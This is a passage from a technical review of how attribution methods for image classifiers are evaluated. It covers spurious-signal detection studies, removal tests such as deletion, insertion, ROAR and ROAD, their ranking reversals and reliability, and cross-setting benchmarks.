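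Randomizing the weights is an imperfect test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that skip connections carry some of the explanation past the randomized weights. Strongly active features also tend to still contribute strongly to the output after randomization, so a map that still marks them may be partly right. These objections matter less when comparing spurious and normal models, since both are trained and their spurious scores show that they respond to the tag very differently.

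Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found the same weakness in networks that diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a signal (a tag, bright vertical lines, or a dark slanting edge) to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images, then measured how much of the signal fell within the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. For Guided Backprop, this share was about the same whether or not the training data contained the signal.

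Still, Guided Backprop does not ignore the model completely. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' maps for tagged images with the ideal map. A method that ignored the model would score the same here as on known-signal detection. For hands, Guided Backprop scored 0.61 with normal models and 0.81 with spurious ones. This 0.20 increase is about the same as for Integrated Gradients (0.46 to 0.67) and larger than for the gradient (0.56 to 0.65). Someone with a clean model for comparison might learn as much from Guided Backprop as from the other methods. But the engineer has only one model, and she would see the tag highlighted whether that model was normal or spurious.

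Blurring removes edges, so the blur also tests the account of Guided Backprop as an edge detector. The results for hands fit this account. Guided Backprop fell from first place to last on known-signal detection, with 0.13 against 0.19 to 0.21 for the other methods, while its cause-for-concern score stayed high at 0.64. The results for knees and dogs fit it less well, because Guided Backprop remained first, with 0.31 and 0.35. No method marked the blur well in any of the three datasets.

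### What the similarity values leave open

On cause for concern, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for hands. Their maps for the spurious and normal models differ, but Adebayo and colleagues still count these methods as failures. Two normal models may also have quite different maps, as the networks trained on heart recordings did. A difference between maps is therefore a warning only if it is larger than the usual difference between two normal models, or of another kind, and cause for concern does not include that comparison.

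Attributions can also be correct when the cause-for-concern score is high. Suppose a spurious model computes 10s + b, where s is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not, and b depends on the bones. A normal model computes b. For an untagged image, Integrated Gradients with an untagged baseline gives s a score of 0 for both models. This is correct because the tag contributed nothing to either output, but it doesn't show how the spurious model will respond when a tag appears. The gradient with respect to s would reveal the defect in this example, since it is 10 for the spurious model and 0 for the normal one. In a real image, however, the tag is a pattern of many pixels, and the gradients for individual pixels of an untagged image do not necessarily reveal that pattern.

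The false-alarm measure is similarly ambiguous, because two maps can be alike when both wrongly mark the signal or when both miss it. For hand images with the blur, Guided Backprop's false-alarm score was 0.51, although its maps barely resembled the ideal one.

### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to reject a defective model. The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told only one of the two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals.

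The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for whole concepts, or the training images that most influenced the model's error on the image being explained. A control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
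| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about possible signals rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. This agrees with the other TCAV experiments, in which the scores revealed a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested that concept. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, did not distinguish a spurious model from a normal one, so TCAV depends on someone naming the signal.

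The explanations had some effect on people who had not been told about the spurious signal. Their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, differences the paper marks as statistically significant. People shown influential training images also gave the normal model a median of 3, so they were not telling the two models apart. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4, so they rated the spurious model lower, but not low enough to reject it.

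Telling people about possible signals lowered the TCAV median from 3 to 2 for the spurious model and from 4 to 3 for the normal model. The gap between the models remained one point, so the warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. The warning changed neither median for SmoothGrad. Among people without explanations, only the median for the normal model fell, which left the spurious model with the higher median. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a larger study might find differences that do not show up in these medians.

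The study included only one attribution method, SmoothGrad, so it does not show whether Guided Backprop, which marks tags clearly but indiscriminately, would mislead people more.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied later that year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They first tested the three measures on artificial heat maps for a network that distinguishes hearts from ovals and has learned to rely on a stripe. Some maps were pure noise, and others were ideal maps, designed to be as informative as a heat map can be. On known-signal detection, the noise maps scored 0.965, almost as high as the ideal maps' 1.000. On cause for concern and false alarm, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and 0.990, nearly the worst possible values.

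Noise does not always score well. Adebayo and colleagues estimated the similarity of two images of random noise at less than 0.00023. The difference may come from the small constants that keep the similarity index from dividing by zero. If pixel values can range from 0 to 1, the constant in the index's main term is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated maps with equal averages and a variance of only 0.00001 each would then score 0.0009 / 0.00092, or about 0.98, because the constant is much larger than the variances. Whatever the cause, a similarity of 0.8 means little without a score for noise from the same calculation.

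Cardozo and colleagues propose a different measure. They train a classifier to look at an explanation and say whether it came from a spurious or a normal model, and the classifier's accuracy is the score. A score of 0.5 is guessing. The idea comes from information theory: with equally many explanations of each kind, the lowest loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same explanations equally often and 1 if they never produce the same one. In practice the trained classifiers did not come close enough to this limit, so the researchers report accuracy instead. By this measure the noise maps scored 0.512 and the ideal maps 0.823.

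For the real explanations, they used two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe, or image-wide noise as the spurious signal. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. The explanations were heat maps from Integrated Gradients. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on new images and the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

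| Data and signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The best type of explanation depends on the dataset. Influential training images rank first throughout dSprites, and heat maps rank first throughout 3dshapes. An accuracy of 0.83 is close to the 0.875 that a perfect classifier would average. The ideal heat maps were identical for both kinds of model when the image lacked the stripe and belonged to the other class, so even a perfect classifier could only guess on that quarter of the images.

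On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for those images. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would find no obvious sign of the defect in them. They conclude that explanations contain substantial information about spurious signals, much of it invisible to people.

The results on people and on classifiers are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person looking at explanations of one model would notice something wrong. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a classifier could learn to distinguish the explanations of many spurious models from those of many normal ones. They trained their classifier on 70 models with the exact signal it was meant to detect, and building those models required knowing the signal. The engineer has one model and no labelled examples. Training the classifier on models with squares and stripes,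 then testing it on models that rely on noise, would be closer to her problem.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline, so unless the researchers rescaled the maps, the classifier could have inferred the model's output from them. If spurious models are less confident about images without the signal, the total alone might be enough to identify them, and the positions of the scores would add nothing. Training a second classifier on the outputs alone would show how much the explanations contribute.

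### From an unknown signal to a suspected one

A user may not know of a signal because it is absent from every image they look at, as in the cause-for-concern measure, or because they have not thought of it even though it is present. The second case is easier, because a map that marks a hospital tag may be enough to make the user think of tags. In the chest X-ray experiments, the test images contained the signal as often as the training images did. The best performers were SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own attribution maps. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks. SHAP was excellent for the tag but poor for the bright lines, perhaps because the tag was small enough to fit inside one of the image patches that SHAP scores.

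Success then depends on how common the signal is. If 20% of the images contain it, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one example. If only 1% contain it, the user needs to view about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and must still recognise it in the map.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, a method that avoids reading so many maps one by one. SpRAy computes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps into clusters, which a person then inspects. If half the images of the digit 0 are red, for instance, the maps form one cluster for images the network recognises by colour and another for those it recognises by shape. Like the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues, SpRAy looks for patterns across many maps, but it needs only the model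 under investigation.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. In most of their datasets, the smallest groups, such as smiling faces without the usual bold watermark, had eight training images out of 800. SpRAy struggled with such small groups and with complex signals. This is a serious limitation because a signal that accompanies nearly every image of a class leaves very few exceptions to form a second cluster.

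Other recent methods describe the suspected signal in words. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for concepts that recur in the explanations of many sound recordings. In tests with five planted spurious sounds, the classifiers learned to rely on four. The method clearly identified three of these. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. The cases are few, but they test what the engineer needs, because the method had to name the signal and the researchers could check the answer.

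Proposing a signal and testing it can also be separate steps. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and suggest superficial patterns that the task does not require. Each suggestion comes with a rule that a computer can apply to any text. *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to test whether the classifier depends on the suspected pattern.

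Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, recommend a similar division of labour. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods usually do better. The autoencoder is more useful for listing concepts that nobody specified. Researchers can then check each one against the data, so an unreliable feature does less harm. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders work best when the spurious feature is simple and often find nothing on data unlike the training data.

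Every method of this kind can find only what its first step can propose. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) still starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor supplies.

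Someone must also decide whether a discovered signal is spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates this for image models by looking for concepts that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data, so someone must first decide which data are unbiased. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) can, under certain assumptions, recover a dominant spurious factor from the change in a model's weights, but someone who knows the domain must judge whether to remove it. *UNBOX* (2026), which needs only a model's output probabilities, discusses a classifier that might associate the class "space bar" with typing at a keyboard. That association would be a defect in a program that must locate the key in a photograph but could be acceptable in one that sorts pictures by topic.

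## Removal tests and why they can reverse a ranking

Researchers have no known answer to check an attribution against unless someone has planted a signal or set the network's weights by hand. Without one, they usually remove features in order of their scores and record how the model's output changes. If the scores are good, removing the top-ranked features should lower the output quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should barely affect it. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) calls insertion and deletion the most popular of these tests. The two tests can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, even for a function of three features.

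### How the tests score an attribution

Deletion starts from the original input. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with some value, such as 0 or the average colour, runs the model and records the output. The tester then replaces the next feature as well, and continues down the ranking. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

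AOPC = ⟨ Σₖ₌₁ᴸ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩ / (L + 1).

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets average over all inputs. A large area is good because the output fell early. The same formula works for removing the least relevant features first, but then a small area is good.

Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order, from most to least relevant. The tester adds up the outputs, and a higher total is better. If the replacement value is the same, insertion produces the same altered inputs as removing the least relevant features first, in reverse order, so the two tests always agree. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses "deletion" to mean removing the least relevant features first, whereas Picard and colleagues use it to mean removing the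 most relevant first, as this report does. Readers comparing deletion scores from two papers need to check which order each used.

Other tests stop at a fixed number of features. Sarpong and Commey describe comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top k features are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only the top k remain. Tomsett and colleagues also study a test that replaces one feature at a time, records the drop Δi = f(x) − f(xᵢ), and computes the correlation between these drops and the attribution scores.

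### Two redundant features

Let

f(x1, x2, x3) = max(x1, x2) + 0.6·x3,

with all inputs at 1, so that the output is 1.6. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. SHAP with a baseline of zeros gives the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), which puts x3 first. If we break the tie in favour of x1, the order is x3, x1, x2. Integrated Gradients has a problem here, because x1 and x2 are equal all along the path and the maximum has no gradient where they are equal. Software that resolves this by sending the whole gradient to x1 returns (1, 0, 0.6), and the order is x1, x3, x2.

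| Test | Better if | x3, x1, x2 | x1, x3, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, summed drops | high | 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.8 | 0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| Insertion, summed outputs | high | 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.8 | 1 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 4.2 |
| Least relevant first, summed drops | low | 0 + 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 | 0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| Correlation with single-feature drops | high | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The order that starts with x3 scores better on deletion but worse on insertion because x1 and x2 are redundant. While both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so the first step of a deletion order that starts with x1 has no effect. When both are absent, restoring either one adds 1 to the output, more than x3 adds. Deletion therefore favours features that the others cannot replace, while insertion favours features that raise the output a lot on their own.

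No other order avoids the conflict, because any order that starts with x3 scores 3.8 on insertion, and every other order scores at most 2.6 on deletion. If the function were the sum x1 + x2 + 0.6·x3, the order x1, x2, x3 would be best on both tests.

When features are redundant, scoring each one by the effect of zeroing it can also fail to give the best ranking for deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) suggests that this method should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion if the test tracks the change in probability. But suppose we lower the weight of x3 from 0.6 to 0.1. The method still ranks x3 first, since x1 and x2 each score 0 when zeroed alone. On deletion, the order x3, x1, x2 now totals 1.3, while x1, x2, x3 totals 2.1.

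### What replaces a removed feature, and how many to remove

The replacement value can change the ranking of methods even for a linear model. Take f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 at (5, 1). Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 5 and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 3, so a method that ranks x1 first scores better. If the tester instead lowers each feature by a random amount that averages 0.5, the expected drops are 0.5 and 1.5, so a method that ranks x2 first scores better on average.

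Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models. When zeros replace the removed features, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input give the best possible deletion order. When the tester adds uniform noise instead, they name the gradient and SmoothGrad as best. However, their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it can only raise a feature's value. The output then falls fastest if the tester starts with the most negative weight, which reverses the gradient's order. The order they state is correct for noise that only lowers feature values. The best methods also changed between zeros and noise in the life-expectancy experiment of Han and colleagues.

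In deep networks, the ranking of attribution methods can depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard and colleagues used deletion to rank more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and the ranking varied widely across 11 kinds of replacement. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found the same with black, white and two kinds of random replacement in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. When they removed single pixels, the rank correlation between two replacements sometimes fell below 0.2, meaning that the two rankings agreed on the order of at most about 60% of the pairs of methods. When they removed square patches instead, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

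However, removing patches is not necessarily a better test. Stassin and colleagues included a map of random numbers among the methods, and both versions of deletion ranked it well on a ResNet-50. A test can therefore be stable across replacement values and still give a good rank to a map that contains no information about the model.

The best features to remove also depend on how many are removed. In the redundancy example, the best single feature to remove is x3, which lowers the output by 0.6. The best pair to remove is x1 and x2, which lowers it by 1, while any pair that includes x3 lowers it by only 0.6. So no deletion order is best after both one and two removals. Møller and colleagues give the condition for one order to be best at every step: the best set of n features must always be part of the best set of n + 1. The example violates this condition for deletion but satisfies it for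 insertion, where the best sets to keep are x1, then x1 and x3, then all three. Summing over all steps selects a single order, but that order may be a poor choice for a user who cares about one particular number of features.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Greying out hundreds of scattered pixels in a photograph produces an image unlike any in an ordinary training set. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-feature classifier to show why this is a problem. The training data determine the boundary between the classes only where there are data; elsewhere, it depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Setting the second feature to 0 can push a whole class across this arbitrary part of the boundary. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, and the tester wrongly concludes that the second feature carried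 the important information.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on normal photographs was 76.68% accurate on normal photographs but only 0.5% accurate on the altered ones. Networks trained on altered photographs were still 63.53% accurate on them. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed because it could not use them in that form.

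The original network's failure may still be relevant to its attributions, because that network may have depended on pixels that a newly trained network can do without. The unmodified test also gives a correct answer to someone who wants to know how a deployed model reacts to grey pixels, perhaps because cameras fail in that way. It becomes misleading when researchers interpret the drop as a measure of what the model uses on normal photographs.

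Insertion is more exposed to this problem than deletion because it begins with an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still reasonably close. The ranking of methods also changed less across replacement values under insertion than under deletion. Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to the unfamiliar starting image, which favours the methods that most quickly restore something the network recognises, whatever the replacement.

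In the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues, unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours were enough to spoil the insertion ranking.

### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further its test accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores. Because the new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, the presence of such pixels alone should no longer lower its accuracy.

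One experiment tested retraining the classifier after removing features. It used artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and a deliberately reversed ranking that put the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

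In ROAR tests on three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. Averaging each method's maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. The three basic methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

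Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Retraining also means that the test uses a different network from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose that a model computes f = x1, and that x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the data. The correct attribution gives all the credit to x1. After the tester removes x1, a retrained model can use x2 instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attribution the same result as one that credits x2. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy problem and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is removed. This can show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original model used.

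### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates another problem, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, so the tester replaces the object with a grey patch. The retrained network can then use the patch's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

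They describe this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third corrects for any of that information hidden in the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same grey value, the network can detect the mask, so the correction is close to zero.

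The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw full images. Qin and colleagues report a more extreme case in which one network chose the pixels and another learned to classify from them. The second network reached 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel, because the pixel's position encoded the class.

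Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed pixels hard to find. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to find all their values together.

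| Rank correlation between method rankings | Fixed value | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When Rong and colleagues replaced removed pixels with a fixed value, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the best of four related methods if they removed the least relevant pixels first, and the worst if they removed the most relevant first. When they used averages of neighbouring pixels instead, it was the best in both orders. Retraining then made little difference to the method ranking, so they dropped it, which cut the time to test one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

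Replacing removed pixels with averages of their neighbours preserves some of the information that removal was supposed to destroy, since a pixel resembles its neighbours. Qin and colleagues add that this approach does not work when very few pixels remain to average. They instead train a second network to reconstruct a complete image from the remaining pixels and give that image to the original classifier, but the result then depends on the quality of the reconstruction.

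We also shouldn't expect a correlation of 1 between the two removal orders. They disagree even in the redundancy example, which has no retrained network that could use information from the mask and whose formula applies to every input. Rong and colleagues similarly note that a method may be especially good at identifying irrelevant pixels, which perfect agreement between the two orders would hide.

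### Blurred maps score better

ROAR and ROAD results also depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its method's maps made them perform as well as the leading methods on ROAR.

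These improvements alone do not prove that the tests are wrong. If a map is a noisy estimate of importance and important pixels lie close together, blurring can average out the noise and rank the pixels better, even if the blurred map contains less information overall.

Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained the classifier. With half of each image removed, accuracy was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about the model, so ROAR would rank the rectangle far above the pixels only because a network can guess scattered pixels from their surroundings. Across the attribution methods they tested, a map's smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. They recommend publishing each map's smoothness next to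 its ROAR score.

### How reliable the tests are on single images

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed ideas from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a known right answer. They applied four attribution methods to one network, which was trained on CIFAR-10 and was 86% accurate: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards from layer to layer. For comparison, they added an edge detector that does not use the network. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels by replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

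When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first if removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking was almost reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition were best, and the gradient multiplied by the input was last.

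Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network needs. Second, DeepSHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input produce negative scores, so removal starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class. Removing them should raise the output, but for 59% of the images the output was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with an output of at most 0.8, these two methods did better than a random order.

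They then measured three kinds of reliability:

| Reliability | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | the method rankings from different images | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | how the scores of two methods vary across images | average correlation of 0.47 to 0.67 for most relevant first, 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel test |
| Internal consistency | two tests of the same method's maps | correlation of 0.11 to 0.77 between most and least relevant first |

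The edge detector affects the first and third rows, but not the second, where the ranges leave it out.

In inter-rater reliability, each image acts as a judge that ranks the methods. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the judges and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value, 0.48, included the edge detector, which consistently ranked low. Without it, that value fell to 0.37.

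The other correlations need careful interpretation. High inter-method reliability may only mean that some predictions are fragile, so the output drops whichever pixels are removed. Fragility may also explain high internal consistency. A large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are, so the drops would correlate negatively if the two tests gave consistent results about map quality. For DeepSHAP the correlation was 0.77, which means that its maps tended to do badly in one test on the images where they did well in the other.

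An average over many images can be reliable even when rankings on single images are not. Suppose that method A beats method B on 60% of images. With only these two methods, alpha is about 1 − 0.48/0.50 = 0.04, because two random images disagree 48% of the time and chance would produce 50%. Over 10,000 images, A wins about 6,000 times, whereas equally good methods would each win about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A would almost certainly come out ahead again on another 10,000 images of the same kind. The average does not show which method gave the better map for a particular image.

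A reliable test can also produce low alpha, since one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships. A precise average can still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues' averages had very narrow margins of error, yet the order of the methods depended on which end of the ranking the removal started from. They present their results as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable, and advise others to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

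Tests that remove nothing can be more consistent. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class in question, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on those two. A map that marked only one pixel, in either of those two photographs, would therefore get a perfect score. For a ResNet-50, alpha reached 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars and 0.71 across all ImageNet classes, but it stayed below 0.6 for a smaller network. Unlike removal tests, this test measures where the evidence for a class lies.

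### Newer repairs

Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without producing strange images. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. Even an image made entirely of replacement values often led the network to predict some class with confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction.

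Filling the gap with a realistic background from an image generator does not solve this. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the tester removes the snow, the generator paints new snow, so the output hardly changes. When the tester removes the dog, the generator adds more snow. The test would therefore penalise an attribution that correctly marked the snow.

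An alternative to the existing replacements is to adjust a replacement image until the activity that reaches the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible. The resulting images removed more information than the existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data. However, each network needs its own image, and the search may not find the best one. Even with this improvement, we can't tell whether the resulting ranking of methods is correct, because these networks have no known answer to compare it with.

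Møller and colleagues optimise the removal test directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains an additional network to rank the pixels. Each training step keeps a randomly chosen number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking so that the original model's output stays close to its output for the full image. The insertion score is this closeness averaged over all numbers of pixels kept. On average, Ra-NEM had better insertion and deletion scores than its competitors, as expected given its training. It also did well on other measures, and its maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights.

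This approach suits someone who wants to know which few pixels are enough to preserve a prediction, because the training goal matches the question. It is less suited to finding out how the model reached its original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimised the insertion curve directly, then examined the computation inside the network. It reports that black images with no content can be enough to produce high confidence. A high insertion score therefore shows that the restored pixels are enough to raise the output along one particular sequence of altered images, but the network may process those images differently from the original.

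## Benchmarks that repeat the comparison across settings

Most evidence that removal tests can reverse a ranking of attribution methods comes from a few networks and datasets. Three benchmarks published in 2024 kept the methods fixed and varied the network, the data and the test. Their results differ on how well a ranking holds in a new setting, partly because they measured this in different ways.

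### The same removal test on many networks

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built a benchmark called Meta-Rank. It compares eight attribution methods that pass a signal backwards through the network, using six convolutional architectures and four image datasets. They tested 13 of the 24 possible pairs of architecture and dataset, each with the highest-scoring pixels removed first and then with the lowest-scoring removed first, which makes 26 settings. In each setting, they tracked the classifier's accuracy as they removed pixels and ranked the eight methods by the result.

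They then compared the rankings for three of the architectures and three of the datasets (satellite photographs, food, and ImageNet). They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones, and called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changes | What stays the same | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | dataset and removal order | 2 of 18 |
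| Dataset | architecture and removal order | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | architecture and dataset | 0 of 9 |

The 0.8 threshold is strict, since swapping the methods in first and fourth place and leaving the other six unchanged lowers the correlation to 0.79. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would exceed 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so 5 strong correlations out of 18 suggest that the datasets share part of the ranking. But some methods changed rank considerably. Guided Backprop did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with the same architecture on the food dataset. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which propagates the output backward layer by layer, was the worst method for one ImageNet network and much better for two others.

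For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data were nearly identical, and the ranking after 50 passes was only slightly different. This suggests that random error in the test does not explain the large differences between architectures, since such error would also have shuffled the rankings within one training run. However, successive versions of one network have a lot in common, so a second network with the same architecture and a different random seed would be a better comparison.

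Duan and colleagues also repeated four settings with ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with averages of their neighbours, and again found no strong correlation. This is limited evidence against ROAD because four of the six comparisons between settings changed both the architecture and the dataset, while ROAD was designed to reconcile the two removal orders on one network. Even on one network, Rong and colleagues reported correlations of only about 0.6, which would not count as strong by Duan and colleagues' standard.

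### Many metrics on the same attributions

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024, first released in 2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues applied 14 metrics to attributions for eight image datasets. Most pairs of metrics correlated weakly. The exceptions included pairs that were the same test with opposite removal orders or different replacement values. On ImageNet, for example, deletion with the average colour and deletion with blurred pixels had a correlation of 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that such pairs are largely redundant and that researchers can save time by running only one metric from each pair.

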